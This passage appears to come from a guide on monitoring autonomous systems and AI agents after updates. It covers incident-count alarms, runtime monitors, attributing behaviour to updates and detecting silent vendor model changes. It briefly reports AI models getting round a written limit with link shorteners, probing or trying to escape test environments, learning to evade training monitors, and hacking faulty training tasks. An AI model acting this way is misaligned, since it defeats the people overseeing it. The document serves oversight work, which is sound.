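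An operator can make outside reports more useful by asking for the time, the place and the number painted on the vehicle, which help it find the right log and software version. It should then search the logs for similar events. If people report one event in 50, three complaints suggest about 150 events. The reporting rate can change quickly, though. After a television story, people may report one event in ten, and complaints will rise fivefold even if the vehicles behave as before. Counts from the vehicles' own logs don't depend on how often people report events.

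### Alarms on incident counts

Weekly counts go up and down by chance, so a modest rise is easy to dismiss. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses until they become convincing. Each week the operator calculates

S = max(0, previous S + count − k),

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. The constant k lies between the normal count and the count that the operator wants to catch. Weeks below k pull S down, but never below zero, so a long quiet period can't hide a later rise.

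Suppose that a fleet normally has one incident a week in which a car blocks a bus lane, and the operator wants to catch a rise to three a week. If incidents occur independently, the best value of k is

k = (3 − 1) / ln(3/1) ≈ 1.82.

With a threshold of 4, the first weeks after an update might look like this:

| Week | Incidents | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 1.82 = −0.82 | 0 |
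| 2 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 1.82 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.18 + 4 − 1.82 | 3.36 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.36 + 3 − 1.82 | 4.54 |

The alarm goes off in week four. The ten incidents in weeks two to four are about 146 times as likely at three a week as at the normal rate of one a week. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the method in effect picks the starting week that looks worst. No single week was extraordinary, since about 8 percent of weeks have three or more incidents even at the normal rate.

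At the normal rate, this chart would give a false alarm once in several years. At three incidents a week, it would take about four weeks to go off. A simpler rule that waits for five incidents in one week would give a false alarm about once in five years and take more than five weeks on average to catch the higher rate. It would have missed the rise in this example.

The operator has to adjust the numbers when exposure changes. If the fleet makes twice as many trips, the normal count becomes 2, the count to catch becomes 6, and k becomes 3.64. The operator also has to limit the number of charts or raise their thresholds, because a hundred charts that each give a false alarm once in seven years will together give about 14 false alarms a year.

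As in a canary release, the operator should also track neutral behavior, such as how often cars stop in each kind of lane or how often an agent contacts the same customer twice in a day.

### Runtime assurance

A chart raises an alarm only after the harm has happened several times. Runtime assurance can act earlier. A simple, trusted monitor watches the system as it operates and, if the system is about to cross a limit, hands control to an equally simple backup, which might stop the vehicle or fly it home. The Department of Defense guidebook for testing autonomous systems recommends runtime assurance, and the method is just as useful after release.

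The monitor must act before the system reaches the limit. Take a drone that flies at 20 meters per second, can brake at 5 meters per second squared, and must not leave a marked area. If the monitor needs half a second to react, the drone needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 meters

to stop. The monitor therefore takes over 50 meters before the boundary if the drone is flying straight toward it. Engineers can check this rule thoroughly because it involves only position, speed and braking. They don't have to understand the neural network that normally flies the drone, and an update to that network leaves the rule in force unless it also changes how fast the drone can fly or brake.

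Like the rule monitors that testers run in simulation, this one misses any tactic that breaks no written limit. It would never act against the drone that hides behind civilian trucks, because that drone stays inside its area and keeps a safe distance from everything. Even a written limit may not stop what it was meant to stop, as Claude's use of link shorteners showed.

Anthropic now applies a similar idea to agents. Since the July incidents, its cybersecurity evaluations have used a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious. If a model appears to be probing aggressively or trying to escape its test environment, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It can recognize attempts that no exact rule describes, but it is a learned program that makes mistakes, so it offers weaker assurance than the drone's braking rule.

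Monitors can also distort training. If a developer trains the next version with the monitor switched on and penalizes each takeover, the system may learn to take the forbidden action in a way the monitor doesn't recognize. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training environments to avoid encouraging this.

Takeovers are valuable data even when they prevent every accident. If the monitor took over twice a month under the old version and twice a day under the new one, the operator should investigate. It is also worth charting how close the system comes to its limits, because a new tactic may bring it near them without crossing them.

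### Did the update cause it?

A tactic that appears soon after an update may have another cause. Say robotaxis begin stopping in bus lanes in October, two weeks after an update, but the city has also closed several parking bays for roadworks. The operator can take scenes recorded before and after the roadworks began and simulate both versions in each. Here are some invented results:

| | Scenes from before the roadworks | Scenes from after |
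|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1 stop in 200 | 2 stops in 200 |
| New version | 2 stops in 200 | 31 stops in 200 |

The tactic requires both the update and the roadworks. The old version handles the roadworks well, and the new version drove normally while the bays were open. If the operator had replayed only old recordings, it would have wrongly cleared the update.

The operator should start each replay early enough for the old version to take a different course. If the simulation begins when the car is already slowing beside the bus lane, the old version may stop there too, although it would never have chosen that street. The operator should also run each scene several times.

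While some of the fleet still has the old version, the operator can also compare real trips by updated cars with those by the others. If stops in bus lanes rise from 2 to 9 per 10,000 trips among updated cars, and from 2 to 5 among the others over the same weeks, something other than the update probably accounts for a rise of 3. The remaining 4 is an estimate of the update's effect. This works only if both groups drive in similar places.

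Comparing an updated system with its earlier version can give convincing evidence that the update caused a new behavior, as in an experiment Anthropic describes. The company suspected that faulty training tasks, which a model could pass by cheating, encourage dangerous behavior, so it trained a model on 80 of them. In simulated cybersecurity incidents, the model then tried to break out of its environment and attack other systems. Without that training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree. Because the company knew exactly what had changed, it could attribute the difference to the training.

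To study the real incidents, Anthropic is rerunning models from the recorded situations with targeted changes to the environment. This can distinguish between explanations that a single replay could not. For example, Claude had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. If the model stops when rerun without that statement, the statement probably contributed.

### Checking that a fix worked

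A fix is another update, so it can fail or create a new tactic. The operator should replay the recorded events and variations on them, then confirm from the logs that every unit is running the new version. Counting events in service makes sense only after these checks.

Operators should count how often a tactic occurs per opportunity. If cars passed a stopped school bus in 2 percent of encounters before a fix, 149 encounters in a row without a pass would rule out the old rate with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the fix had cut the rate by at least 90 percent would take about 1,500.

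People also tend to order a fix after an unusually bad spell, which can make a useless fix look effective. If the true rate is two incidents a week and the operator acts after a week with five, the next week will probably have fewer than five even if the fix does nothing. A before-and-after comparison should leave out the weeks that triggered the alarm. It is better to compare against units that don't yet have the fix.

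The operator should also check what the system does in place of the old tactic. A robotaxi that no longer stops in bus lanes may have begun stopping on crosswalks, and a count of bus-lane stops would make the fix look completely successful. The best protection against this is to repeat the full behavioral diff on the fixed version. The operator can then restart the incident chart from zero, in case a later release brings the old tactic back.

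Reviewers can also dismiss a correct alarm as a false one. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes done this with warnings about faulty training tasks, which left those tasks in use for longer. To catch such mistakes, an operator could have a second person review a sample of dismissed alarms.

### When the vendor changes the model without notice

All of this assumes that the operator knows when an update happened. An operator that rents a language model may not know, because the vendor can change the weights, the hidden instructions or the servers without changing the model's name or address.

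Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to the problem in 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In one test, the March version recognized nearly all of a set of prime numbers and the June version almost none. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the set was prime. The March version tended to call any number like these prime and the June version to call it composite, so neither was really checking. The test showed a large change in GPT-4's behavior but could not show that its mathematical ability had declined.

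OpenAI had openly labeled those two versions as different. For an operator with no such label, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a statistical test of whether two interfaces serve the same model. It can also compare one interface at two different times. The user collects answers to the same prompts from both and counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The test statistic is

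average agreement within A + average agreement within B − 2 × average agreement between A and B.

Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 20 of 50 positions on average, while answers from different sources agree at 14. The statistic is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. A program then shuffles the source labels many times and recalculates the statistic each time to see whether chance could explain this result. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give 12 or more, the sources probably differ.

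With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against models the researchers had compressed or watermarked. They then checked 31 commercial interfaces to Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Some of the eleven differed more from the original than an entirely different model would have.

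A dollar is cheap for one audit but adds up if the operator wants to check every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that the prompt "x" is enough to detect a change in the model. They request a single token in reply, along with the model's scores for the most likely tokens, and test whether the average scores have shifted. Only 23 percent of the interfaces they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many vendors, returned these scores.

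Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. Even with randomness switched off, tiny variations in computing make the model answer sometimes with one token and sometimes with the other. A slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so the model always gives the same token. If a tie is intact and both tokens are equally likely, three answers to the same prompt will match by chance a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five of five such prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

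The table shows the yearly cost of hourly checks at OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1. Accuracy here is the chance that the test gives a changed model a higher difference score than an unchanged one, so random guessing would have an accuracy of 0.5.

| Method | Must the vendor return token scores? | Cost per year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | No | $332 | 0.88 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | No | $146 | 0.67 |
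| Token scores for "x" | Yes | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Tied first tokens | No | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The first three rows come from the 2025 paper and the last from the 2026 paper, which used more models, so small differences between the two papers' results mean little. The benchmark also favors sensitive methods because many of its changes are tiny, some as small as a single training step. An operator may not care about changes that small.

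In service, the 2025 method flagged 37 suspected changes on 189 interfaces over more than four months. It flagged none on OpenAI's 19 interfaces. No vendor confirmed a specific change. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, although one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The 2026 method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 interfaces in 23 days. One matched Together AI's public changelog, which showed that the vendor now sent requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

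These tests show that something changed, but not whether the change matters. A new graphics chip or a retrained model can each produce a positive result, and the result may be no stronger for a model that has begun to threaten customers than for one that prefers shorter sentences. A pass is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test to check unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the samples tested. A vendor could also recognize the monitoring prompts and answer them with the old model, although it would risk embarrassment if caught.

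An hourly test that needs few resources is best used to decide when to run a more demanding one. After an alarm, the operator would want to compare the old and new versions on its own tasks, but the old version may no longer be available. The operator should therefore save a new set of complete runs on those tasks every week or so, while nothing seems wrong. The saved runs can then be used in place of the old version, at least on the tasks they contain.

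### Systems that return little or no data

An underwater vehicle may be able to send only a few kilobytes until it surfaces, but it can still count how often it switches from one operating state to another. The 64 states suggested earlier for a patrol drone allow 4,032 possible switches, so a table with a two-byte count for each takes about 8 kilobytes. The vehicle can send its version number and the highest counts first, and keep the full record for when it returns.

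Such a summary can show that the new version spends far more time near civilian boats, but nobody can use it to replay what happened, so the operator may have to recall one vehicle early and read its complete log. The developer of an office agent that runs on a customer's private servers has a similar problem, because the customer may agree to share only counts of this kind.

Missing logs can hide a new tactic if the tactic itself causes drones to be lost. Suppose a unit flies 100 missions after an update, ten drones never come back, and the logs of the other 90 show no unsanctioned tactic. The tactic could have occurred in anywhere from zero to 10 percent of the missions. The enemy may have caused the losses, but a drone that has learned to fly low behind obstacles might also lose its radio link and crash. The unit should compare its losses before and after the update, and chart them like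 any other incident.

A weapon that destroys itself on impact returns no log, so its operator has to rely on what it transmits before impact, video from other aircraft, and accounts from people on the ground. Sending a few of the updated weapons on recoverable practice flights, with the warheads removed, would provide complete logs, but only for situations the unit can stage.
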